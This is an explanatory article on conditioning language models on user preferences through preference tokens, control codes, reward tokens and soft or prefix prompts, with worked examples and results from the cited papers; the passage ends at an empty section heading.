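# Preference tokens and soft prompts for conditioning language models on user preferences

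## Preference dimensions, special tokens and soft prompts

A language model generates text one piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece from the text before it. Changing that earlier text therefore changes what the model is likely to write. Preference tokens and soft prompts both use this to fit responses to a particular user. A preference token is a short marker in the input, such as "Helpfulness:5", that states how much of some quality the user wants. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that are learned in training and placed before the user's text. These vectors need not match any word. Both methods are forms of conditioning, which means giving the model an extra input that makes some responses more likely and others less likely, without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set in training. The practice descends from control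 codes, which are labels that developers put in front of training text to mark what kind of text follows.

Suppose Ana and Ben both ask, "Can I take ibuprofen every day for my back?" Ana wants two blunt sentences, while Ben wants a page covering the risks to his stomach and kidneys, the medicines he shouldn't combine with it, and when to see a doctor. In the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) treats differences like this as legitimate differences in what helps each person, and separates them from disagreements about quality. She gives the similar example of a medical professional and a patient, who need different health information.

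A preference dimension is a quality on which users differ and responses can be scored. Ana and Ben differ on two, length and caution. Cautious answers tend to be longer, but "See a doctor first" is short and cautious, and a long answer can be reckless. Length can be scored by counting words, but caution needs a human or AI judge, and the setting can be no more precise than the judge. In *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained a model on tokens for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. GPT-4 scored the first two using written descriptions of what separates a 1 from a 5, so "Helpfulness:5" in their system means helpful by that standard.

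### From text to vectors

Before text reaches the network, a program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design on which current language models build. The paper's English–German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Each token has a number, which selects one row of the embedding table, a grid with one row per vocabulary entry. The row is a vector, 512 numbers long in the base version of the original Transformer. From this point on the network works only with vectors, so a row or two of numbers represents the word "ibuprofen".

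Attention then moves information between positions. In each layer, every position has a query, a key and a value, three vectors that the layer computes from whatever the position holds so far. To update one position, the layer compares its query with the keys at the positions open to it, turns the results into shares that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

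Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key, and softmax is the function that produces the shares. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the comparisons from producing values so large that training stalls.

In the decoder, the part of a Transformer that generates text, each position can attend to itself and to earlier positions, but not to later ones. Every later position can therefore attend directly to a marker at the very front, however long the answer gets. The marker's keys and values are the same whatever the question, because nothing comes before it. However, the share of attention it receives from later positions varies. Each position's shares add up to one, so more attention to the question, the conversation so far or other instructions leaves less for the marker, and the formula doesn't guarantee it a minimum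 share.

A special token is a new entry in the vocabulary, with its own new row in the embedding table. The row has no useful meaning until it is trained. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), another position paper, proposed training only this row, so the model's output is unchanged whenever the new token is absent from the prompt. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They appended "Give me a [new token] answer" to ordinary questions and trained each token on 2,100 examples.

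Two of their tokens closely fit Ana's and Ben's preferences. One stood for short text. The model's default answers averaged 787 words and the training examples averaged 90. On 100 new questions, the token closed 105 percent of that gap, so the answers were even shorter than the examples. For the long-text token, the target average was 1,512 words, up from 778, and the token closed only 36 percent of the gap. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced it with the model's own plain-English description of what it meant, the description closed 39 percent, so the problem is probably not the token but the small model, which seems to have trouble writing at that length however one asks.

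A soft prompt's vectors are not looked up in the embedding table. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), the user's $n$ tokens select their rows as usual and form a matrix $X_e$. The soft prompt is a separate matrix $P_e$ with rows of the same width, and the network receives the two stacked as $[P_e; X_e]$. The rows of $P_e$ have no token numbers, so nobody can type them. For an 11-billion-parameter model, five of these rows contain 20,480 numbers, 4,096 each.

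Special tokens and soft prompts are more alike than their names suggest. Lester and colleagues describe a soft prompt as a fixed prompt of special tokens in which only the embeddings of those tokens can change. If the model's weights are frozen in both cases, a special token at the front and a one-vector soft prompt are equivalent for the attention layers, since each supplies one trained vector in first position. They differ in how they are used. A soft prompt usually sits at the front as a block, while a special token is in the vocabulary, so a user can write it into a sentence. Hewitt and colleagues found that combining two special tokens in one prompt, or negating one, worked quite well. A simpler kind of preference token adds no row to the embedding table. The developer writes the tag in ordinary characters, the tokeniser splits it into existing tokens, and the model learns in training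 what the sequence means.

### Learning from preference pairs

The simplest way to give a tag its meaning is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with example responses and adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable, by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. For conditioning, the developer also adds a tag to each prompt giving the score of its response, such as 5 for a good response or 1 for a poor one. Poor responses are therefore useful too, because they show the model what the low setting means.

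Scored examples are not always available, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write a good one. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a judgement of which is better. From many such pairs, a developer can train a reward model, a network that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for how good a response is. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The reward model is hard to train well, and a poor one can undermine all the training that follows,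 according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about that penalised objective: its best solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solved for $r$, this expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities, plus a rescaling term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. What is left is a loss on preference pairs. It is easiest to read with a shorthand, $g$, for the gain of a response, meaning how far its log-probability has moved from that of the reference model:

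$$g(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $|\mathcal{D}|$ their number, so the loss is an average over the pairs.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the judge preferred and $y_l$ the other one.
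- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from after supervised fine-tuning.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how closely the trained model keeps to the reference.

A positive gain means a response has become more likely since the start of training. The loss falls when the preferred response's gain rises relative to the other response's, and training steps are larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

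Suppose Ana and Ben compare the same two answers about ibuprofen, and Ana prefers the blunt one while Ben prefers the cautious one. Let $m$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ for Ana's pair, which is positive when training has favoured the blunt answer. Ana's pair contributes $-\log\sigma(m)$ to the loss and Ben's contributes $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The sum is smallest at $m=0$, where the model has moved towards neither preference.

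With more judges, the model favors the majority's answer by more than the majority's share. Gârbacea imagines 60 percent of judges preferring direct answers and 40 percent preferring nuanced caveats. The loss is then lowest where $\sigma(m)=0.6$. This agrees with a lemma in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), which states that a reward fitted to pooled pairs reproduces the share of judges on each side; they call the result majority voting. At $\sigma(m)=0.6$, $m$ is about 0.405, and with $\beta=0.1$ the odds of the direct answer against the nuanced one rise by a factor of $\exp(4.05)$, or about 58. A model that began by giving the two equally often would then choose the direct one about 98 times in 100. Real training runs seldom reach the exact minimum, so the shift in practice may be milder.

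An extra input $u$, which holds the user's tag or vectors, removes the conflict. The model then computes $\pi_\theta(y \mid x,u)$, so the margin can be positive with Ana's input and negative with Ben's, and both terms of the loss can fall together. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) state the goal in the same form in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, with a reward $r(x,y,u)$ that depends on the user as well as the prompt and the response.

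### What training changes and what each user costs

The methods differ in which parameters they train. Guo and colleagues trained the model's weights and used scored data to determine what each tag means. Lester and colleagues froze the weights and trained only vectors, with one set per task. The same method would work with one set per user. Li and colleagues trained the weights and a set of user vectors together. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did the same with preference ratings from real people.

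| Arrangement | Stored per user | Supplied at inference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training changes the weights; scored data give each token its meaning | Nothing, or the levels the user has chosen | The token, with a level for each dimension the user wants to control | Guo and colleagues |
| Training changes only the vectors; the weights stay frozen | The vectors (20,480 numbers for five of them in an 11-billion-parameter model) | The vectors, or a new token that selects them | Lester and colleagues; Hewitt and colleagues |
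| Training changes the weights and the vectors together | The user's own vectors, or a few coefficients for mixing shared ones | A user identifier, or a generic one for a stranger | Li and colleagues; Kirk and colleagues |

The mixing coefficients in the last row save a lot of space. Li and colleagues built each user's soft prompt as a weighted combination of $K$ shared ones, so with $K=10$ each user adds only ten numbers to store. A new user gets the generic user embedding, a soft prompt trained on all users' preference pairs without user identifiers.

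Storage rarely decides the choice between tags and vectors, though. A tag works on Ben's first visit, provided he knows that he wants caution and the developer has trained a token for it. Vectors can capture preferences he has never stated, but only from his feedback, and Xie and colleagues point out that one person's interactions are often too few to learn much from. Sharing vectors between users is partly meant to get around this shortage.

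Whichever arrangement a developer picks, they need to check whether the output follows the setting, what information the setting carries, and which changes make the setting stop working.

A model that follows a setting should do more than give visibly different answers at the extremes. If Ana moves a length setting from 1 to 3, her answers should get somewhat longer without becoming less accurate. The short-text and long-text tokens of Hewitt and colleagues show why a setting should be tested in both directions.

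It is harder to establish what a user's vector encodes. If every answer Ana preferred was short, blunt and correct, a vector trained on her choices may encode her taste for brevity or bluntness, or a preference for correct answers that she shares with everyone. Comparison with the untrained model doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but comparison with a model trained on everyone's pairs can at least separate Ana's own preferences from shared ones. Kirk and colleagues included such a model for that reason. Another test is to use Ana's vector for Ben and see what changes.

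Several changes might break the conditioning. Ana may ask about her taxes when all her feedback was about medicine, the conversation may run to thirty turns, or a system prompt may require full explanations. The developer may also replace the model. Learned vectors are specific to the weights they were trained with, so they generally have to be retrained for a new model. A tag's text can be reused, but it has the same effect only if the new model has been trained on the same kind of scored data.

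## Control codes and reward tokens, 2017 to 2023

Training a model on tags requires labels for a lot of text. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) split about a million reviews from the film site Rotten Tomatoes into 2.8 million sentences and labelled each sentence on six properties. They took two properties from the site's records, namely the reviewer's rating and whether the reviewer was a critic or a highly regarded amateur. They used crude rules for the other four. A sentence counted as personal if it contained "I" or "my", and as descriptive if at least 35 percent of its words were adjectives. They used word lists to determine whether it was about plot, acting, production or effects, and measured its length in words.

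Their network was an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Each setting selected a learned vector of 20 numbers, and the network received all six vectors at every step along with the previous token. By contrast, the model processes a tag at the front of the text only once. Later systems otherwise use the same procedure of training with the true labels, then letting the user choose the labels at inference.

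How well a setting worked depended heavily on how its labels were produced. When Ficler and Goldberg requested a personal voice, every generated sentence contained the pronoun, and 85.7 percent of the sentences they requested as descriptive met the adjective rule. The professional setting was vaguer. Annotators compared a sentence generated as professional with one generated as non-professional, and the majority picked the professional one 72.1 percent of the time. Sentiment labels were also imprecise because every sentence received the rating of its whole review, so a sentence praising a film's soundtrack was labeled negative if the review was negative overall.

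To test a combination the model had never seen, they also deleted all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot, retrained the model, and asked it for personal sentences about the plot. All the output was personal and 82.4 percent of it was about the plot, compared with 97.8 percent for a model trained on all the sentences.

### Control codes from the source of a text

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, took the idea to a Transformer with 1.63 billion parameters and 140 gigabytes of text. Nobody could label that much by hand, so they used what they already knew about each text, which was where it came from. Wikipedia had a code, as did Amazon reviews, Project Gutenberg's books and various sections of the discussion site Reddit. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens, put the source's code first in each, and trained the model to predict every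 token from the code and the tokens before it:

$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$$

Here $c$ is the control code, $x_i$ is the $i$-th token and $x_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. The user picks $c$ at inference. Given the opening words "A knife" and the code Horror, the model generated "handle pulled through the open hole in the front". With the code Reviews, it generated text about a knife being a tool and this one doing the job well.

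Users could also add a second code. The code "Reviews" followed by a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy case. Part of the training text began with its web address, so users could get finer control by making up an address in the same format. Keskar and colleagues invented a CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime minister and changed only the year. The model wrote a story about Bush for 2007, Obama for 2014 and Trump for 2018.

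These are selected samples, so they show that the codes can work but not how often. The codes also covered a limited range of topics. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which used CTRL for comparison, counted around 50 codes and found matches for five of its seven test topics, but none for military or space.

A larger difficulty for user preferences is that a control code for a source brings in every trait that texts from that source share. If Ben wants a cautious answer about ibuprofen, he needs a label for caution alone. The code for a medical forum would also bring in the forum's slang, its usual post length and the remedies its members favour, and it would make the answer cautious only if the forum's posts are cautious.

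### Scores in place of sources

The star rating in CTRL was already a score, supplied by customers. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, had software score the model's own writing instead, which makes labels available for any quality that software can judge. They wanted to remove toxic language, unwanted sentiment and repetition from GPT-2, an open model that OpenAI had released in 2019. For toxicity, the method runs as follows:

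1. **Sample.** GPT-2 writes continuations for 85,000 training prompts.
2. **Score.** Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, gives each continuation a number from 0 (toxic) to 1 (non-toxic).
3. **Sort.** The program ranks the whole pool by score and cuts it into five equal parts, or quantiles.
4. **Tag.** Each quantile has its own special token, which goes into the input with the prompt.
5. **Train.** The model learns to produce each continuation from its prompt and token, with a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2. Training draws equally on all five quantiles.
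6. **Ask for the top.** The model writes new continuations with the top quantile's token in its input. These join the pool, and the process returns to step 2.

After training, the developer always supplies the top token. Its meaning is relative, since it stands for the best fifth of the pool at the time. Lu and colleagues found that during training, toxicity fell in every quantile, even the worst. "Helpfulness:5" in the system of Guo and colleagues refers to a fixed standard, so a developer can't use the two kinds of token interchangeably.

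The test used 10,000 prompts with 25 continuations each. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic was 0.520 for GPT-2, 0.035 for Quark, and 0.044 for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Quark's text was also slightly more fluent than PPO's, as measured by how well a larger GPT-2 could predict it. But the Perspective classifier scored toxicity in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to that classifier. Human judges saw a smaller difference. They rated Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21 percent of comparisons and more toxic in 7 percent. Against PPO on the same kind of prompts, they rated Quark's text less toxic in 12 percent and more toxic in 12 percent.

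The bad continuations, kept apart by their tokens, still teach the model how to write. When Lu and colleagues trained on only the best quantile, the probability of toxic output on the validation prompts fell further, to 0.014, but the text became much less fluent. The number of distinct two-word sequences, relative to length, also dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of high-scoring examples.

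Quark's sentiment experiment is more relevant to preferences because it tested whether the token could override the prompt. From neutral openings, GPT-2 wrote positive continuations 50 percent of the time, CTRL 62 percent and Quark 95 percent. From negative openings, the figures were 0, 19 and 47 percent. So even a token that the developer had trained for this one purpose failed more than half the time when the opening was negative.

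### "Good" and "bad" from the start of training

Quark starts from a finished model, whereas *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) adds the tokens during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. An automatic scorer rated each sentence of text or line of code. Segments that reached a threshold score got a "good" token in front of them, and the rest got a "bad" one. Tagging segments worked much better than tagging whole documents. To generate text, the developer starts the model with the "good" token.

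"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" tested this method, called conditional training, on three tasks: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses and phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide. On each task, the paper compared five training objectives, including conditional training, with ordinary pretraining. It measured unwanted content with the same scorers that had labelled the training data, and capability partly by how closely a model's probabilities matched those of GPT-3, a far larger model.

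| Objective | What happens to low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | It stays, behind a "bad" token | On the Pareto front for all three tasks |
| Filtering | Documents with a low average score drop out, and the model sees the others several times | Strong reduction in unwanted text, but the largest capability loss on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | The model learns to make its tokens less probable | Large reduction for offensive text, slight for the other two tasks |
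| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less in the loss | Slight reduction, with a marked loss of capability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, except that the weight depends on how the score compares with the model's own estimate | Slight reduction, with a marked loss of capability |

On the offensive-text task, conditional training cut the average toxicity score by a factor of about 13, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues then used another language model to search for prompts that would trigger the unwanted behaviour. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models still did better than the ordinary ones, by up to a factor of ten for offensive text and personal information, but their scores kept getting worse with each round and showed no sign of levelling off.

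Conditional training reduced capability only slightly for ordinary English. It slightly beat ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage, and came close to it on a set of text classification tasks after further training. On HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, it trailed ordinary pretraining by more, and filtering matched or beat conditional training. The samples were also somewhat less varied.

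Most developers would rather add tags to an existing model, so the result on fine-tuning matters more in practice. Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that were 50 or 90 percent through pretraining and used the tokens only for the remainder. On personal information, the final score was 0.0013 with tokens throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with tokens for the last half, and 0.0023 with tokens for the last tenth. Even the last tenth is a larger share of training than in the fine-tuning runs they cite for comparison, which took less than 2 percent of the training budget.

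"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" (2023) concludes that a model does better if it never learns to imitate unwanted text than if it has to unlearn the habit. That may be right, but the runs that introduced the tokens late also saw fewer tagged examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. The models also had only 124 million parameters, which was small even in 2023. Later tagging methods, such as SteerLM and controllable preference optimisation, still used fine-tuning and gave each preference dimension its own scale.

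### Why the tag works

The loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. With a tag in the input, the frequencies that count are those among examples with the same tag. A model with enough data and capacity therefore learns $p(y\mid x,\text{good})$, the share of response $y$ among the good responses to prompt $x$. Bayes' rule breaks this into parts:

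$$p(y\mid x,\text{good})=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{p(\text{good}\mid x)}\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so it only rescales the result. Each response's new probability is proportional to its original probability times how often the scorer rates it good.

Suppose there are two kinds of answer to the ibuprofen question. In the training data 70 percent are blunt and 30 percent are careful. A scorer for caution marks 20 percent of the blunt answers and 80 percent of the careful ones as good. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are blunt and 140 of these get the "good" tag. Another 300 are careful and 240 of these get it. That makes 380 good answers:

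$$p(\text{blunt}\mid\text{good})=\frac{0.7\times0.2}{0.14+0.24}\approx0.37\qquad p(\text{careful}\mid\text{good})=\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.14+0.24}\approx0.63$$

With the tag, the careful answer is now more likely than the blunt one, but Ben still gets a blunt answer more than a third of the time. The share of outputs that the scorer would rate as good rises from 38 to 58 percent. A system that maximised the score would give the careful answer every time and reach 80 percent. Conditioning only reweights the answers the model already gives, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero, and a common mediocre answer can remain more likely than a rare excellent one.

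The solution of the penalised objective behind DPO has the same form, with $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ as the multiplier. Conditioning on "good" is the special case where the reward is $\log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$ and $\beta$ is 1. With reinforcement learning, a developer can lower $\beta$ to favour the highest-reward answers more strongly. A tag can't be adjusted this way at inference, although a stricter threshold in training has a similar effect.

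Another way to strengthen the effect is to repeat the procedure. If the developer treated the tagged model's output as new data, scored it and trained again, the careful answer would go from 63 percent to 87, and to 96 after a third round. Quark's loop does something like this, but more slowly because it keeps the old samples in the pool and penalises movement away from GPT-2. The formula also fits one of Lu and colleagues' side experiments. When they generated the new samples with random reward tokens instead of the top one, toxicity was much higher, since most of the new data no longer came from the better part of the distribution.

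### Asking for scores that training seldom contained

If good answers are common, the denominator $p(\text{good}\mid x)$ is harmless. It causes trouble when the user requests a score that hardly any training example had. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, studied this in agents that take a series of actions. Their tag is the return, the total reward collected over a whole run. The training data come from earlier runs by some other agent, and the learned rule for choosing an action $a$ in state $s$, given a requested return $g$, is Bayes' rule again:

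$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=p(a\mid s)\,\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g\mid s)}$$

If no run from state $s$ ever achieved $g$, this divides by zero and the data don't determine an answer. A neural network will still output something, but its training gives no reason to expect that output to be any good. If a few runs achieved $g$, the answer exists, and the network has to estimate it from those few. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a worst-case bound on the loss from imperfect learning. It contains the factor $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest share of runs, over all states, that achieved the return requested there. The factor is 5 when $\alpha$ is one fifth and 1,000 when $\alpha$ is one in a thousand.

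Conditioning on return can also fail when outcomes depend on luck. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a safe action and a gamble. With illustrative numbers, the safe action always returns 0.99, while the gamble returns 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. Every run in the data that reached 1 had gambled, so an agent conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles, and its average return is 0.01. More data doesn't fix this, because the agent has correctly learned which action precedes a return of 1, even though that action isn't the best one.

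Their experiments with neural networks support the same conclusion. They trained agents to steer a point across a plane to a goal, using data from a random walk that drifted towards one corner. When the reward rose gradually near the goal, the return-conditioned agents performed well. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost no run in the data had a positive return, and requesting a positive return didn't produce one. On standard robotics datasets, methods that can combine good steps from different runs usually did better, though return conditioning did well on a small set of high-quality human demonstrations.

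A chatbot's answer is a simpler case because it usually gets one score at the end instead of a reward at each of many steps. Rare scores and luck still cause problems. If one example in a thousand has "Helpfulness:5", the model has little to learn that tag from, and "Helpfulness:6" has no trained meaning. Luck comes in when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose solid answers reliably get a 4, while rambling ones usually get a 2 but occasionally get a 5 by mistake. A model asked for a 5 will then ramble, because only rambling answers got a 5 in training.

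Quark's quantiles partly protect against a lack of examples for the top token, which always covers the highest-scoring fifth of the pool, however low the scores are. But Quark ranks samples from all prompts together, so a hard prompt may have no samples in the top fifth. For that prompt, the model has to apply what it learned about the top token from easier prompts.

The shortage gets worse when users set several dimensions at once. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the same reweighting rule for a list of returns, one for each objective, so the mathematics extends easily, but there may not be enough data. Three dimensions with five levels each make 125 combinations, and some will have almost no examples. When Ficler and Goldberg deleted one combination, control over the plot setting got worse but did not collapse, which is mildly encouraging. However,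 both settings in that combination were common separately, so the result provides little evidence about a level that is itself rare.

### Source labels in pretraining since 2025

Recent work on tags in pretraining has returned to labelling text by its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each web page's domain name before its text, as CTRL had done with web addresses, and tested whether this helps even when the label isn't used afterwards. Their method, MeCo, includes the domain names for the first 90 percent of pretraining and omits them for the last 10 percent. The final stretch is essential because a model that always saw a label in training averaged only 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without one, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model and 56.7 for MeCo.

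MeCo reached a score of 56.7 after training on 160 billion tokens of text, while the ordinary model needed 240 billion. Gao and colleagues found the gain at all four model sizes they tried, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. They ran each experiment only once, but expect little variation between runs.

The labels can also steer the model, even though training ends without them. Gao and colleagues began each benchmark's prompts with a suitable invented web address, such as a fictional quiz site for factual questions. This raised MeCo's average score by half a point and barely changed the ordinary model's. The choice of address mattered more when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a test of common-sense questions, MeCo scored 54.7 without a label, 60.9 with the address of a real trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address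 made random samples from both models less toxic, with a larger effect on MeCo.

In one check, they replaced every domain name with a random string, and the benchmark average was still 56.7. Grouping pages from the same source therefore seems to be enough for faster learning. Steering with an invented address probably needs meaningful names, because the model can only make sense of a new name if its parts resemble names it has seen. Labels that only group pages would not help someone who wants to express a new preference by writing a new tag.

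Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages generated from formal grammars, where every hidden property of a text was known. Models pretrained with labels were worse at inferring those properties from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. Plausibly, a model that can get the properties from a label gets less practice at inferring them from the text. If the same holds for natural language, the harm would fall on users who type one short question and set no tag. Chat assistants get much more training after pretraining, and Gao and colleagues didn't study how that training interacts with the labels.

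## Soft prompts since 2021: how they are trained and what they hold

A soft prompt needs only examples of the output the developer wants. Training searches for input vectors that make those examples likely, even if no one can name what the examples have in common. Control codes and reward tokens, by contrast, need a label for every piece of training text, and someone has to decide beforehand which qualities to label.

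### Prompt tuning

Lester and colleagues called their 2021 method prompt tuning. It works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a number of vectors, $m$, and gives them starting values.
2. The program takes a batch of training examples, looks up the embeddings of each input text, and places the $m$ vectors in front of them.
3. The frozen model computes the probability of the wanted output, and from it the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning.
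4. Backpropagation works out how the loss would change with each number in the $m$ vectors. The calculation runs back through every layer of the model but leaves the weights as they were.
5. The program moves the vectors a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then returns to step 2 with new examples.

In its plainest form, the update in step 5 is

$$P\leftarrow P-\eta\,\nabla_{P}\big[-\log \pi_\phi(y\mid [P;X])\big]$$

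where $P$ is the matrix of learned vectors, $X$ the embedded input, $y$ the wanted output, $\phi$ the frozen weights and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 steps with 32 examples in each. Their learning rate was 0.3, which is 300 times the rate they used for training weights. The procedure doesn't depend on this particular loss. A developer who has Ana's choices between pairs of answers can put the DPO loss in its place.

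With $m=10$ and embeddings 4,096 numbers wide, the soft prompt has 40,960 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 82 kilobytes, while the model's weights might take up 14 gigabytes. Training time and compute don't shrink in the same proportion, because every step still runs the full model forwards and backwards. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* that prompt tuning takes much longer in total than ordinary fine-tuning.

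Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on T5, a family of Google models, at five sizes up to 11 billion parameters. They measured performance on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. On the smaller models, prompt tuning did worse than training all the weights, but the gap shrank as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion parameters.

The other choices also mattered less as models got larger. Most of the models needed more than one vector to do well and gained little from going beyond 20, but the largest did well with a single vector. Starting from the embeddings of the words that the model should answer with worked best and starting from random numbers worked worst, but these differences disappeared at 11 billion parameters.

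The frozen model's original training caused more trouble. T5 had been trained to fill gaps in text, marked with special symbols, and not to continue ordinary text. A soft prompt often couldn't override this. On many tasks the mid-sized models never produced a permissible answer and scored zero, and only two of the five sizes worked well. Lester and colleagues fixed the problem by training T5 to continue ordinary text for another 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as in its original training. Today's chat models are trained this way from the start, so they don't have this problem. Ana's soft prompt could still face a milder version if her assistant's training has left it with a strong tendency to give long, hedged answers.

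Freezing the weights helped the model answer questions from most sources outside its training data. Lester and colleagues trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on questions from other sources, scoring the overlap between each answer and the correct one from 0 to 100. On textbook questions, the soft prompt scored 66.8 and the fully trained model 54.3. The soft prompt also scored slightly higher on three other sources and slightly lower on two. This is mildly encouraging for a user like Ana, who gives feedback on medical answers and then asks about her taxes. However, only the subject changed and the task stayed the same, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a user's preferences carry over.

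### Prefixes at every layer

Three months earlier, Li and Liang (2021) had proposed a more powerful version in *Prefix-Tuning*. A soft prompt enters at the input layer, and the frozen layers compute keys and values from it as they would from any other input. A prefix supplies the keys and values directly at every layer. Training can therefore set the keys and values that later positions attend to at, for example, layer 20, without finding an input vector that would produce them.

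The price is a larger number of parameters. In a model with 32 layers, and with keys and values as wide as the embeddings, a ten-position prefix has

$$10\times 32\times 2\times 4{,}096 = 2{,}621{,}440$$

numbers, 64 times as many as the soft prompt above. This is still small next to the model. Li and Liang's prefixes for GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters, had 250,000 to 500,000 numbers, or about 0.1 percent of the model.

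Li and Liang's main task was turning tables of facts into sentences. From a table listing a coffee shop's name, food, price and customer rating, GPT-2 wrote a short description. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with human-written versions. On the restaurant data, the prefix scored 69.7 and full fine-tuning 68.2. When they trained only ten vectors at the input, the score fell to 62.2, and doubling the number of vectors didn't help. That gap looks large beside the T5 results, but Li and Liang used a much smaller model and a different task. Lester and colleagues found that the gap closes with scale, which may explain part of the difference.

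On news summaries the prefix did slightly worse than fine-tuning, which scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference text. The prefix scored 36.05 with 2 percent as many parameters as the model, and 35.05 with 0.1 percent. Performance peaked at a prefix length of about 200 positions for summaries and 10 for tables, then dropped a little as the prefix began to overfit.

The prefix had its clearest advantage with few training examples, which is the usual situation for a single user. With 50 to 500 examples, it beat fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU points on average. Text generated with the prefix also tended to be more faithful to the table. When fine-tuned on 100 or 200 examples, the model gave the coffee shop a low customer rating, although the rating in the table was "average".

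Training a prefix directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values, so Li and Liang trained a smaller matrix and a feedforward network that expands it into the prefix. After training, the developer keeps only the prefix. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) argues that this helps because the same network produces the keys and values, so they share structure and can be estimated well from fewer examples. Prompt tuning at the input worked on SuperGLUE without the extra network.

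### Supplying the vectors at inference

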